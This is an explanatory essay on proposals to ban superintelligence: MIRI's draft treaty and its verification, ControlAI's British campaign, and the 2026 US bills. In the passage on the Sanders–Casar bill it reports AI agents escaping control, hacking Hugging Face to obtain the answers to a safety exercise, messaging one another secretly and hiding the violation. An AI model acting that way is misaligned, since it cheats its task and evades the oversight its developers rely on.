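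Inspectors can easily recognise a data centre once they are inside, but they must then find out what the chips are doing. Training usually requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so the coalition could insist on slow connections between them. Inspectors could also repeat some of the work an owner had declared and check whether the results matched. An owner might disguise training as something harmless, and MIRI's *Summary* of its governance team's 2026 papers describes a way to detect this from how chips behave during different kinds of work. If no method gave enough confidence, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

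A member that suspected a hidden site could request a challenge inspection. The country concerned would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to twenty times a year. However, the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could veto one on its own territory. This would make the draft's strongest method of inspection least effective against the two countries most able to cheat, although a veto would look very suspicious and each country would still have its own spies.

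Whistleblowers might reveal what satellites and inspectors missed. The draft offers them and their families asylum and cancels any contract that forbids them to speak. A large secret project would employ many technicians, and one of them might come forward out of fear of what they were building. But a small project with carefully chosen staff would be harder to expose, and a government could keep employees quiet by threatening relatives who could not leave.

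### Answering a violation

A member accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself. If the council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions. If these measures failed, or in an emergency, any member could take what the draft calls "Protective Actions" against a country inside or outside the agreement. These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres.

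Yudkowsky had proposed airstrikes in his TIME essay, and the draft adds conditions. An attacker would have to target only the dangerous AI work, state publicly what would end the attack, and stop when the danger ended. Other members would promise not to treat a justified attack as aggression. Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the computer worm Stuxnet, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the June 2025 airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites. Like the Iraqi reactor that Yudkowsky cited, these targets were in a country without nuclear weapons. The threat would work between the coalition's two leaders, the United States and China, only if each believed the other might risk nuclear war over a data centre.

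### Three other plans

In their research agenda for MIRI, Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, described four ways governments might respond to advanced AI:

- **US National Project:** the American government races to build it first and control it worldwide.
- **Light-Touch:** governments regulate companies lightly and let them continue.
- **Threat of Sabotage:** countries restrain each other by threatening to wreck any project that gets too far ahead.
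- **Off Switch and Halt:** countries build the means to stop dangerous AI work, then agree to use it.

They considered every scenario except the last unacceptably dangerous, and the draft agreement is a detailed version of it.

In the same scenario, Yudkowsky and Soares's book suggests that nobody should own more than eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024 without international supervision. Training on eight H100s would take four years to reach the draft's cap. The stricter limit would slow secret training but give inspectors more small clusters to find. Scher and colleagues say the coalition might eventually need to lower its own limit to eight.

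*A Narrow Path*, a plan that the campaign group ControlAI published in 2024, aims to keep humanity safe from superintelligence for at least twenty years while countries build stable institutions. It would limit computation and also ban particular abilities, such as improving other AIs or escaping from the computers that hold the AI. These bans address what people fear more directly than limits on computation do, but they are harder to check before a model exists. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* opposes an American ban on new data centres because other countries could go on building. It proposes agreements that bind each country only if the others are bound too.

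*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, presents a faster plan called Plan A. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, heads the project. Scott Alexander contributed some of the writing and described the plan in *Introducing Plan A* on his newer blog, Astral Codex Ten. Under the plan, the United States and China reach a deal by 2029, trace nearly all AI chips, and move them to data centres that both countries audit. The two governments then let companies train better models under a ceiling that they raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause when AIs are about as capable as the smartest humans. They keep these AIs under guard and use them for years of alignment research, and superintelligence arrives in 2040.

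Plan A includes an off switch but no long halt, so it does not fit neatly into any of MIRI's scenarios. It warns that going too slowly would give the deal time to collapse and cheats time to catch up. Even with this slowdown, change would be bewilderingly fast. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, describes an economy that roughly doubles every year, with only 8 percent of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s.

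Much of the disagreement between MIRI and the AI Futures Project is about whether people could safely use human-level AI to solve alignment. Scher and colleagues doubt it, because early human-level AIs might be too weak to solve the problem, while stronger ones would be harder to trust. The AI Futures Project expects guards and monitoring to work on AIs at the level of human geniuses, though not on a superintelligence. It also describes a longer shutdown, Plan S, which one author said might even be better than Plan A.

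One LessWrong reader complained that Plan A would let researchers publish their discoveries, and wanted to restrict advanced AI knowledge to people with security clearance. Another asked what would happen if the American and Chinese governments both learned of a very efficient way to build superintelligence. Each could then use it on a few hidden chips. MIRI's draft has this problem too, because it tells researchers to report any dangerous discovery they make by accident and requires the technical body to pass on everything it learns to both governments.

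### How many chips could a country hide?

The most common objection to any such agreement is that China or the United States would sign it and cheat. In its post on cheating, MIRI concedes that some chips would escape, and the author guesses they would be equivalent to 10,000 to 500,000 H100s.

Ten thousand H100s in one place could reach the draft's cap in 28 hours and 10²⁶ FLOP in about four months. With 500,000, reaching 10²⁶ FLOP would take a little over two days. The cap could not restrain a government with that many secret chips, so the ban would depend on how hard it is to use them unnoticed. Intelligence agencies can be expected to find a building with about 10,000 chips. Spreading the chips out would slow the training and require more technicians, any of whom might talk. Hidden chips would also wear out and be hard to replace.

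MIRI thinks the remaining chips would probably not be a major concern. That is plausible near the low end of MIRI's range, but near the high end the coalition would have very little time to find and stop a secret project. The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could trace 98.5 percent of chips, and that a country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with the rest. If the estimate is right, it supports a temporary agreement better than one that must last several decades.

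A reader of MIRI's post asked about Latin American drug cartels, which have money and a record of defying governments. MIRI replied that member countries would crack down on smuggling and that few people know how to build frontier AI, though some might defect. A cartel would also find it much harder than a government to hide a large data centre from the country it was in.

### Why China might agree

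China has reasons to sign. Alexander argues that it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it, and that it also has to worry about social disruption and extinction. More immediately, the draft would normally let members buy AI chips from each other, which would end much of the American restriction on chip sales that began in 2022. The United States could still veto sales of the machines that make chips.

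The United States might refuse for the same reasons. Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would give up America's lead, and they do not think either government is worried enough to sign. They expect this to change if leaders come to see the danger. They suggest starting with small steps, such as a hotline and a promise not to launch cyberattacks on power grids and hospitals. The two countries would then warn each other before large training runs and test inspection methods, and only then negotiate a cap.

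Friedman's critique of Plan A, *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that a plan cannot simply assume the political change it depends on. Plan A puts its own chances of happening at 3 to 15 percent. The criticism also applies to MIRI's draft, although the draft never predicted that governments would adopt it. A draft is still useful if a crisis suddenly makes leaders want one, because negotiators would then have little time to work out what counts as a cluster. Until then, smaller measures have a better chance. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) recommends "AI safety in parallel" and calls it modest but vital.

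### Power over everyone else

An agreement strong enough to stop superintelligence would give its enforcers a great deal of power. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because whoever builds an obedient superintelligence could rule everyone else. They think between one and ten people might control it on the present course. They also point out that governments already inspect nuclear plants and keep some nuclear research secret. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends Plan A's rules on chips by comparing them to American rules on addictive medicines such as Xanax, which burden manufacturers far more than the public.

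This is a good answer for chips, since most people will never own sixteen H100s. It is less convincing for researchers, because the draft would forbid them from teaching or publishing certain ideas. American law has treated some nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, but the courts have never settled whether this violates freedom of speech. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

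Other countries would have more reason to object. The United States and China could amend the agreement by themselves, and every other member would have to accept the change or leave, which would mean giving up its registered chips and advanced chipmaking equipment. The council would also review any military attack, but because it decides by consensus, the United States or China could block a finding against itself. Scher and colleagues kept the council small so that it could act quickly, and they expect it to grow. India or France would probably want a vote before letting foreign inspectors into its data centres.

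### What people would give up

Under the draft, people would keep the AI they already had. Companies could sell it, adapt it within limits and build specialised systems for tasks such as medical diagnosis, but they could not build the more capable general models that might cure diseases or make everyone richer. Scher and colleagues accept this drawback.

Whether a ban is worthwhile depends heavily on how likely superintelligence is to cause human extinction. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose superintelligence would prevent nearly all of these deaths, and a ten-year ban would remove the risk of extinction entirely. Up to 600 million people would then die because of the delay. A 10 percent risk of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, so the ban would be worthwhile, but a 1 percent risk amounts to only 80 million, so it wouldn't be. Anyone who also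 cares about future generations will accept a much longer delay, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing. The figures would change if the ban only reduced the risk, or if AI prevented fewer deaths.

Alexander also worries that the longer people wait for better AI, the longer they must survive nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics without its help. He still thinks decades of delay would be justified.

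### How a ban would end

The draft has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest that countries might lift the ban once alignment researchers had a record of several years of solving problems and experts agreed that their methods would work on a superintelligence. Countries would also need protection against misuse, and perhaps a single international project to build the first superintelligence. Because the council decides by consensus, either the United States or China could keep the ban in place after everyone else was satisfied.

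The ban might also end because a member left. A member could withdraw with a year's notice, during which it would have to remove or disable its registered chips. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions, and a large country might defy sanctions too. The draft mentions stronger safeguards, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, but does not adopt them.

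Arms agreements often fail sooner than hoped. According to Friedman, the AI Futures Project estimates about a 48 percent chance that its own deal would collapse or be seriously weakened within ten years. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the world's AI chips, which might force a country that broke the agreement to spend a decade or more rebuilding its industry. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI. If the agreement collapsed, a country with 100,000 H100s could therefore exceed the old training cap in about three hours.

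## How lawmakers and governments received the case for a ban

On 30 March 2023, the day after TIME published Yudkowsky's call for a worldwide shutdown, Peter Doocy of Fox News raised it at the White House press briefing. He told the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, that an expert from MIRI expected everyone on Earth to die unless AI development stopped indefinitely, and asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good. People in the room laughed. Jean-Pierre joked about his delivery, then spoke in general terms about the government's work on the risks of AI.

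By December, senators were inviting MIRI to discuss the subject. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, had been holding closed meetings called AI Insight Forums, and the eighth was about risk, alignment and "doomsday scenarios". In a written statement, MIRI's Malo Bourgon asked for regulation at home, an international coalition on AI and controls on computing hardware. In May 2024, after the forums, Schumer and three colleagues published a plan that did not include the halt MIRI wanted. They proposed spending at least $32 billion a year on AI research outside defence.

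These episodes show that the subject quickly became respectable in Washington, but not how many politicians took it seriously. Campaigners and a LessWrong contributor later tried to count those who did.

### ControlAI in Parliament

ControlAI, the campaign group that published *A Narrow Path*, started emailing British lawmakers in December 2024, when it had no contacts in Parliament. Its staff offered each lawmaker a briefing on superintelligence and the risk of extinction, then asked them to sign a public statement. By early 2026 they had briefed more than 150 lawmakers, and 112 had signed.

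The campaign had signatures from 125 politicians by 5 May 2026, according to an assessment by lgonza and a co-author. Of these politicians, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. About three people worked on the campaign full-time. When they met a politician who did not already support it, they got a signature about 48.5 percent of the time. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatures, so many signers must have agreed by email or before a meeting began. ControlAI's British subscribers also sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which brought in an estimated five to ten signatures.

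Gabriel Alfour, who devised the strategy, had co-founded Conjecture, the company that accused people in AI governance of hiding how worried they were. He used these results to make a similar complaint. He wrote that many experts had warned ControlAI that politicians would not be receptive to arguments about extinction, superintelligence or binding regulation. Some had advised it to stick to current issues, but Alfour concluded that the experts were wrong.

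He thought a campaign has to get people's attention, inform them, persuade them and give them something to do. Most policy organisations, in his view, worried too much about persuasion, and therefore about looking respectable. He found persuasion the easiest step, because politicians already want to stay alive. Most of those he met had never heard of superintelligence or of what it would take to prevent it. So he wanted policy groups to tell lawmakers about extinction first, and to think about compromises and the Overton window once everyone had heard.

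The results show that the experts' advice was wrong for Britain in 2025. They are weaker evidence about 2018 or 2019, when advisers in Washington were keeping quiet about extinction. As evidence, Alfour most often shows people the one-sentence statement on extinction that the heads of the leading AI companies signed in 2023, and no such document existed before then. A campaigner in 2018 with only MIRI's arguments might have had a much harder time.

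### Eight other campaigns

It is hard to know whether 125 signatures in sixteen months is a lot, so lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, chosen to vary in size, method and political setting. They looked at how many people each campaign recruited, how long it took, how many staff it had, and what advantages it started with. They concluded that ControlAI was among the fastest and most efficient campaigns they had found in recent British politics, and that giving it more money would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction.

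Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded and that works with ControlAI. They disclosed this, and also that ControlAI had a chance to comment on their draft. They also published their figures, so readers can check the conclusion.

Counting every signatory, ControlAI gained about 7.8 a month. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a Climate and Nature Bill and which the assessment considers probably the closest match, gained about 3.7. But ControlAI's total includes peers and members of the devolved legislatures, while some of the other campaigns counted only MPs. Comparing MPs alone gives a different picture:

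| Campaign | Aim | MPs | Months | MPs a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Binding rules on the most powerful AI | About 46 | 16 | 2.9 |
| Zero Hour | A climate and nature law | 192 | 66 | 2.9 |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on EU membership | 87 | 12 | 7.3 |
| The Big Ask | A binding climate law | 412 | 42 | 9.8 |

On this measure ControlAI was no faster than Zero Hour and much slower than the other two. It did better after adjusting for staff, since the Big Ask, run by Friends of the Earth, had ten to twenty people working on Parliament and about 200,000 members of the public writing letters. But it still did not clearly beat Zero Hour. ControlAI gained about 2.6 signatories of all kinds a month for each full-time person working on Parliament, while Zero Hour gained 3.7 if it had one such person and 1.9 if it had two.

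The better argument for ControlAI is that its subject was less familiar, so it had to explain what superintelligence was before it could ask for anything. Zero Hour began after Parliament had passed a climate law, set a net zero target and declared a climate emergency. When the People's Pledge started, polls showed 61 percent support for a referendum, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days. The Big Ask's 412 MPs signed an early day motion, a kind of parliamentary petition that commits them to very little.

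The other five comparisons are less useful because they measure different things. Greenpeace collected pledges from 223,737 voters, and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign signed up 1,152 local councillors in two months during the war in Gaza. Results UK, an anti-poverty charity, has 375 parliamentarians in the groups it supports, but took forty years to reach that number. The Net Zero Scrutiny Group was a faction of Conservative MPs who already knew one another. The Conservative Environment Network once had more than 130 MPs and lost many of them at the 2024 election, which is a risk for any campaign that depends on one party.

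The comparison therefore supports only the conclusion that a few people with an unfamiliar message recruited politicians about as efficiently as well-known campaigns with familiar ones. The claim about cost-effectiveness depends on whether signatures lead to laws and whether those laws would reduce the risk, which the comparison doesn't measure. The Big Ask got its law in 2008. The People's Pledge wanted a referendum, and Britain held one in 2016, though many others had also demanded it.

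### What a signature shows

ControlAI's statement reports that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority. It praises specialised AI but warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It asks Britain to keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems.

A politician who signs the statement publicly accepts some striking claims. But its sentence on extinction only reports what others have said, and the statement contains no call for a ban or a pause. The promise it mentions was in the manifesto on which Labour won the 2024 election, so a Labour MP could sign without opposing party policy.

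One critic of Alfour's argument tested how much the signers cared. The critic counted 35 MPs among the first 112 names, picked five and searched for what they had said about AI. One, Ben Lake, had given a speech on superintelligence and the need for countries to cooperate. For the other four, the critic found either nothing or comments about deepfakes, sexualised images of women and the effect of data centres on the climate. The critic also found that 33 MPs had signed a motion in February about the dangers chatbots pose to children, and suspected that many MPs would sign something critical of AI whatever the reason.

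Five is a tiny sample, and MPs have many subjects to follow, but ControlAI could do the same check for everyone on its list. If signers asked more questions about superintelligence in the year after signing than in the year before, and similar MPs who had not signed showed no such increase, that would be much better evidence than the number of names.

Another reader thought information might be enough to get lawmakers to sign a vague statement, but that they would pass a law that costs companies a lot of money only if they were persuaded of the whole argument. Alfour replied that he wanted a series of public actions, each harder and more important than the last, which would make the signatures a first step.

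Most of the people ControlAI reached were also not in government. lgonza and the co-author searched official records from late 2024 to the end of 2025 and found at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and companies or other supporters of the industry, and about one with ControlAI. Some of that gap is to be expected, because ministers meet companies as part of their job and ControlAI mostly approached backbenchers. But backbenchers can't introduce a government bill, and the ministers who can were hearing mainly from the companies a ban would restrict.

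### What Congress had said by January 2026

For *What Washington Says About AGI* (2026), LessWrong contributor zroe1 tried to measure opinion in the US Congress from members' public statements on AI. zroe1 spent a few hundred dollars on having an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, search the web for every current member's statements. A second model, GPT-4o, then scored each member on how seriously they took artificial general intelligence, how worried they were about existential risk, and how much they focused on competition with China. zroe1 plotted the scores against a standard rating of how liberal or conservative each member was.

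The first model found no substantial quotes about AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress, so zroe1 left them out of the plots. Few of the rest had said anything that took general AI seriously, and those who had were not concentrated in either party. The parties differed in their worry about existential risk only at the extremes, and both were preoccupied with China. zroe1 also found that the members who knew the technology feared it, although people who already fear something may be more inclined to study it.

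Anyone can repeat the method at little cost, but it has obvious weaknesses. If the first model missed a speech, the second could not score it, and a senator who feared AI but had said so only in private would look unconcerned. Politicians also change their minds. zroe1 called the summaries subjective and noisy, and admitted relying on AI to write much of the code. The finding that few members had discussed general AI is fairly safe, because a model would have to miss many speeches to get that wrong, but the finer comparisons between parties are less reliable.

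This fits what ControlAI saw in Britain. zroe1 measured what politicians say unprompted, while ControlAI measured what they will sign after a briefing. Few legislators may mention superintelligence even when many would worry about it if asked. ControlAI was also testing this in America, where the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff briefed 18 members of Congress and the staff of more than 90 offices in about nine months.

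### From statements to draft laws

On 18 March 2026 a group of British MPs proposed a power to shut down AI in an emergency. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supported ControlAI, drafted the proposal with ControlAI's help as an amendment to a government bill on cyber security. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and the Welsh party Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it.

The amendment would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to be shut down if there was a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure, serious damage to national security or severe harm to human life on a large scale. The minister would also have to report on what could cause such an emergency and consider superintelligent AI in the report. The shutdown power is close to the "off switch" that MIRI wants governments to build, but it would cover only Britain, and most of the largest computing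 clusters are elsewhere. By early May the House of Commons had not considered the amendment. Backbench amendments rarely pass unless the government accepts them.

The House of Lords had already held two debates on the subject in January, one on the risk of extinction and one that considered an international moratorium on superintelligence. Alfour counted these among the campaign's successes. His critic pointed out that the Lords debate five to ten subjects every working day and have little power.

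In Canada, one ControlAI employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months. According to lgonza and the co-author, the meetings led to several hearings on superintelligence and then to a campaign to prohibit its development, which goes well beyond the British statement.

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require companies to submit advanced models to the Energy Department for testing and approval before deploying them, the libertarian magazine Reason (2025) reported. The bill did not forbid superintelligence, but it would require the department to estimate whether AI systems could reach it and recommend what to do about it.

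### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. In *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, Stan (2026) reports that Sanders compared AI development to a race towards a cliff, where the driver has to brake because easing off the accelerator is not enough. MIRI had used a cliff to make the same point.

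The act would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as either a system that outperforms people at most mental work or one that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. An early summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, had also covered systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks, so the sponsors narrowed the first definition before introducing the bill.

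The act would also pause the development of advanced AI, which it defines as systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. Companies could not train another model on the scale of GPT-4. That threshold is ten times the cap in MIRI's draft treaty and a tenth of the level at which President Biden's order required companies to report.

The pause would begin at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would also have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A president who disliked the department and never staffed it would therefore keep the pause in force.

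People who broke the rules could go to prison for up to twenty years, which the sponsors compared to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Their early summary also included a "corporate death penalty", under which the government could force companies to close.

The bill would start an American pause before any international ban, without waiting for China. It would also direct the new department to work with the State Department towards an international ban. Casar said that some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to America pausing first. They have a point, since MIRI's own governance team thought a pause by America alone would gain little time. Sanders compared the problem to nuclear arms control and noted that Ronald Reagan, a conservative, had negotiated with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev.

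The bill to ban artificial superintelligence, S. 5493 in the Senate, seemed unlikely to pass from the start. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, pointed out that Republicans controlled Congress and that lawmakers had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. The Alliance for Secure AI, which wants action on superintelligence, praised the sponsors but did not endorse the ban, and asked for "a more measured approach". Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026, and it will lapse when the present Congress ends in January unless both chambers pass it first.

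### Does the bill ban today's AI?

Besides superintelligence, the bill forbids systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which it defines as any characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, including the ability to deceive humans, to modify the system's own functions, and to give "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

Del Schlangen argued in Reason in November that the bill would ban systems already in use. Under the bill, nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of the listed traits. These include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the capacity to get around restrictions to hack into computers. The sponsors said when they introduced the bill that today's models can do both, so by their own description the leading companies' models would be illegal.

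Schlangen also cited an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models had been improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. The bill covers systems that automate research as well as those that "greatly" accelerate it, so it could apply even if doubling the pace doesn't count as "greatly" accelerating research. Schlangen added that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

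The sponsors have a partial reply. Casar said when announcing the bill that AI models had already become too powerful to control properly, so he probably wouldn't consider it a flaw that the bill covers some of them. He also said that the bill would not pause all AI, and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. Under the early summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, which suggests that a company could keep a model if it removed the forbidden ability.

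That would be difficult for the most important trait, because a model that writes good software can also help write the software that trains AI, and nobody knows how to remove only the second ability. MIRI's draft avoids this problem by letting people keep their existing models and regulating new training. The objection is right about the drafting, even if one supports a ban. People facing twenty years in prison need to know what is illegal, and "could lead to" superintelligence is a poor guide when experts disagree about what could. The limit of 10²⁵ operations is much clearer, because a company can calculate how many operations a training run will use before starting it.

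Casar has since proposed a narrower bill. In early November he posted "Ban RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement. He told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against it should be a priority for the next Congress and might attract some Republicans. When the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the existing bill. Schlangen noted that the existing bill uses the term only once and never defines it.

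### Where the demand came from

Casar's slogan uses an idea that rationalists discussed for years but did not invent. The British mathematician I. J. Good described machines designing better machines in 1965. The bill's causes are also hard to trace, because by 2026 many people were making the argument that MIRI had once made almost alone.

Sanders and Casar gave their own reasons for the bill when they announced it on 3 September. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, first cited a series of hacking incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged that their AI systems had escaped control and broken into other companies' computers. In July, more than a thousand AI agents at OpenAI had got onto the internet on their own and exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages. OpenAI took nearly two weeks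 to notice. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the agents had been taking part in a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face to find the answers to their assignment. They told one another that they were violating their instructions and tried to hide the violation.

These events are closer to what MIRI had predicted, a machine that knowingly uses forbidden methods to reach its goal, than to the harms most politicians were discussing. But the news could alarm a senator who had never read MIRI's work.

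The sponsors also used the companies' own words. In their announcement, they said that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause development if their technology advanced faster than their ability to make it safe, and accused the companies of doing little to keep that promise. Sanders had done the same in March, in a bill to stop the construction of data centres. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) quotes Elon Musk's comparison of AI to "summoning the demon" and the prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. The bill also cited the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter and its later statement on superintelligence.

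Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar had been interested in jobs for longer than in extinction. Dahlkamp and Brugger (2026), in *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence*, describe them as leading voices on the left about mass unemployment, and quote Casar urging Democrats to become "AI populists". The new bill also fits their wider dislike of rich technology executives, whom its announcement calls oligarchs. Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, would want the same ban even if charities owned the companies.

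The hacking incidents explain why the sponsors acted in September better than why they chose a ban. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. It would have a federal standards agency publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely, Common Dreams reported. Lawmakers who had read the same news could therefore propose either voluntary guidelines or a permanent ban. The ban was an option partly because other people had spent years arguing for it.

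The bill's wording resembles that of MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025, which defines superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". The early summary of the bill speaks of systems that can plan and execute the "disempowerment" of humanity, and by the time Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, the definition also included humanity's destruction. Laws don't usually define a technology this way, so the resemblance suggests that someone who worked on the bill had read MIRI's draft or something based on it, though it doesn't show how much influence that person had.

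Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said the present course would most likely end in an existential catastrophe. Statements like this may have helped the sponsors more than anything from MIRI, because politicians can more easily dismiss an outside institute than people who build the technology.

The rationalists' influence is easier to see in Britain, where ControlAI briefed the MPs, wrote the statement they signed and helped to draft the amendment. ControlAI is a campaign group that did not come out of LessWrong, but Alfour writes on the forum and makes an argument about extinction that its members would recognise. In America, rationalists and their allies supplied a demand and some of its language, and the incidents and the companies gave politicians a reason to use them.

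### Policies with more support

President Trump has rejected the idea of a ban. On 22 September he told the United Nations General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Some rationalists had feared that their warnings would provoke this reaction. There is no sign that the warnings caused it, since company leaders had been telling governments much the same thing.

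Other governments have not asked for new regulators either. In early September all the members of the G20, a group of large economies, endorsed principles that advise against creating agencies just for AI, according to Forkast, a trade publication. The principles recommend relying on each industry's existing rules.

Yet the Trump administration has intervened in AI development more than its speeches suggest. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not create a licence. But that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and allowed them back on 1 July. OpenAI limited the release of another model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump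 Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice. A company may hesitate to decline a voluntary test if the same government can take its products off the market.

This arrangement could stop a dangerous release but is hard for outsiders to judge. In early November the administration was refusing to publish information about the framework, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Testing finished models would also not protect against a model that becomes dangerous during training or while its developer uses it internally.

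Three proposals in Congress would put some of these powers into law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes them as the major proposals for regulating frontier AI. Each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. An earlier House draft, which the Office of Rep. Trahan summarised, also put its main AI body in the Commerce Department. Adding a body to an existing department is a smaller change than creating the new cabinet department that Sanders and Casar want.

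The proposals differ mainly in what a company would have to do before it could build or sell a stronger model:

| Proposal | Main demand on companies |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Approval before an advanced model is released |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for unintended harm to third parties, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
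| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | No new training at or above 10²⁵ operations until a new department sets rules, and no superintelligence at all |

Of the three proposals, none of which was law, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to the ban because it could slow the growth of AI's abilities as well as check finished models. It had one Republican backer in early December. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, which would seem alarmingly slow to anyone who expects superintelligence within two years.

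Some company leaders wanted more action on AI than the president did. Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that heads of technology companies were urging the United Nations to act as Sanders unveiled his bill. Amodei had called for a slowdown that month, and OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Musk supported the call.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei wanted Congress to make companies assess their models' risks, admit outside testers and let evaluators work inside their laboratories, and to let the government block risky training. After building a much stronger model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, but the wait is aimed at recursive self-improvement, the process Casar wants to ban.

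David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The phrase means that an industry has gained control of the rules meant to restrain it. Critics made a similar charge in 2023, when Politico wrote about Open Philanthropy's fellows and proposals to license powerful AI. The charge has some merit, because Anthropic can afford risk assessments and resident inspectors more easily than a small competitor could. But the company that had to wait would be whichever one had just built a much stronger model, often Anthropic or one of its largest rivals.

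Sanders objects to leaving the rules to company leaders for a different reason. He thinks they will not stop when they should. Amodei's plan would let them continue unless the government found a particular danger. Whether that is enough depends a good deal on what evaluators can learn in 60 to 90 days. If tests can reliably show that a model is safe to use for building its successor, a short wait would provide most of the benefit of a pause. MIRI thinks no such test exists for a superintelligence.

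## What political work has done to rationalist discussion

If politics damages reasoning, as the 2007 essay warned, rationalists should have begun to reason worse once they took up AI policy. LessWrong's Oliver Habryka expected a community that spent most of its time on something like political advocacy to "very quickly go insane". He feared that advocates would exaggerate, lie or otherwise act immorally to gain power. Honest people would then leave, and the ideas behind alignment research would become muddled for both the advocates and the public. He advised young people who had just become interested in the future of humanity not to spend their first few years converting others.

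Someone asked why, with the world at stake, rationalists couldn't give up a little honesty to win and become honest again later. One reply used a thought experiment in which Gandhi is offered money to take a pill that makes him slightly more willing to commit murder. After the first pill he minds murder a little less, so he has less reason to refuse the second. People who give up some honesty may likewise care less about keeping the rest. A more practical reply was that people give power to those they trust not to abuse it, so dishonest advocates lose the allies they need.

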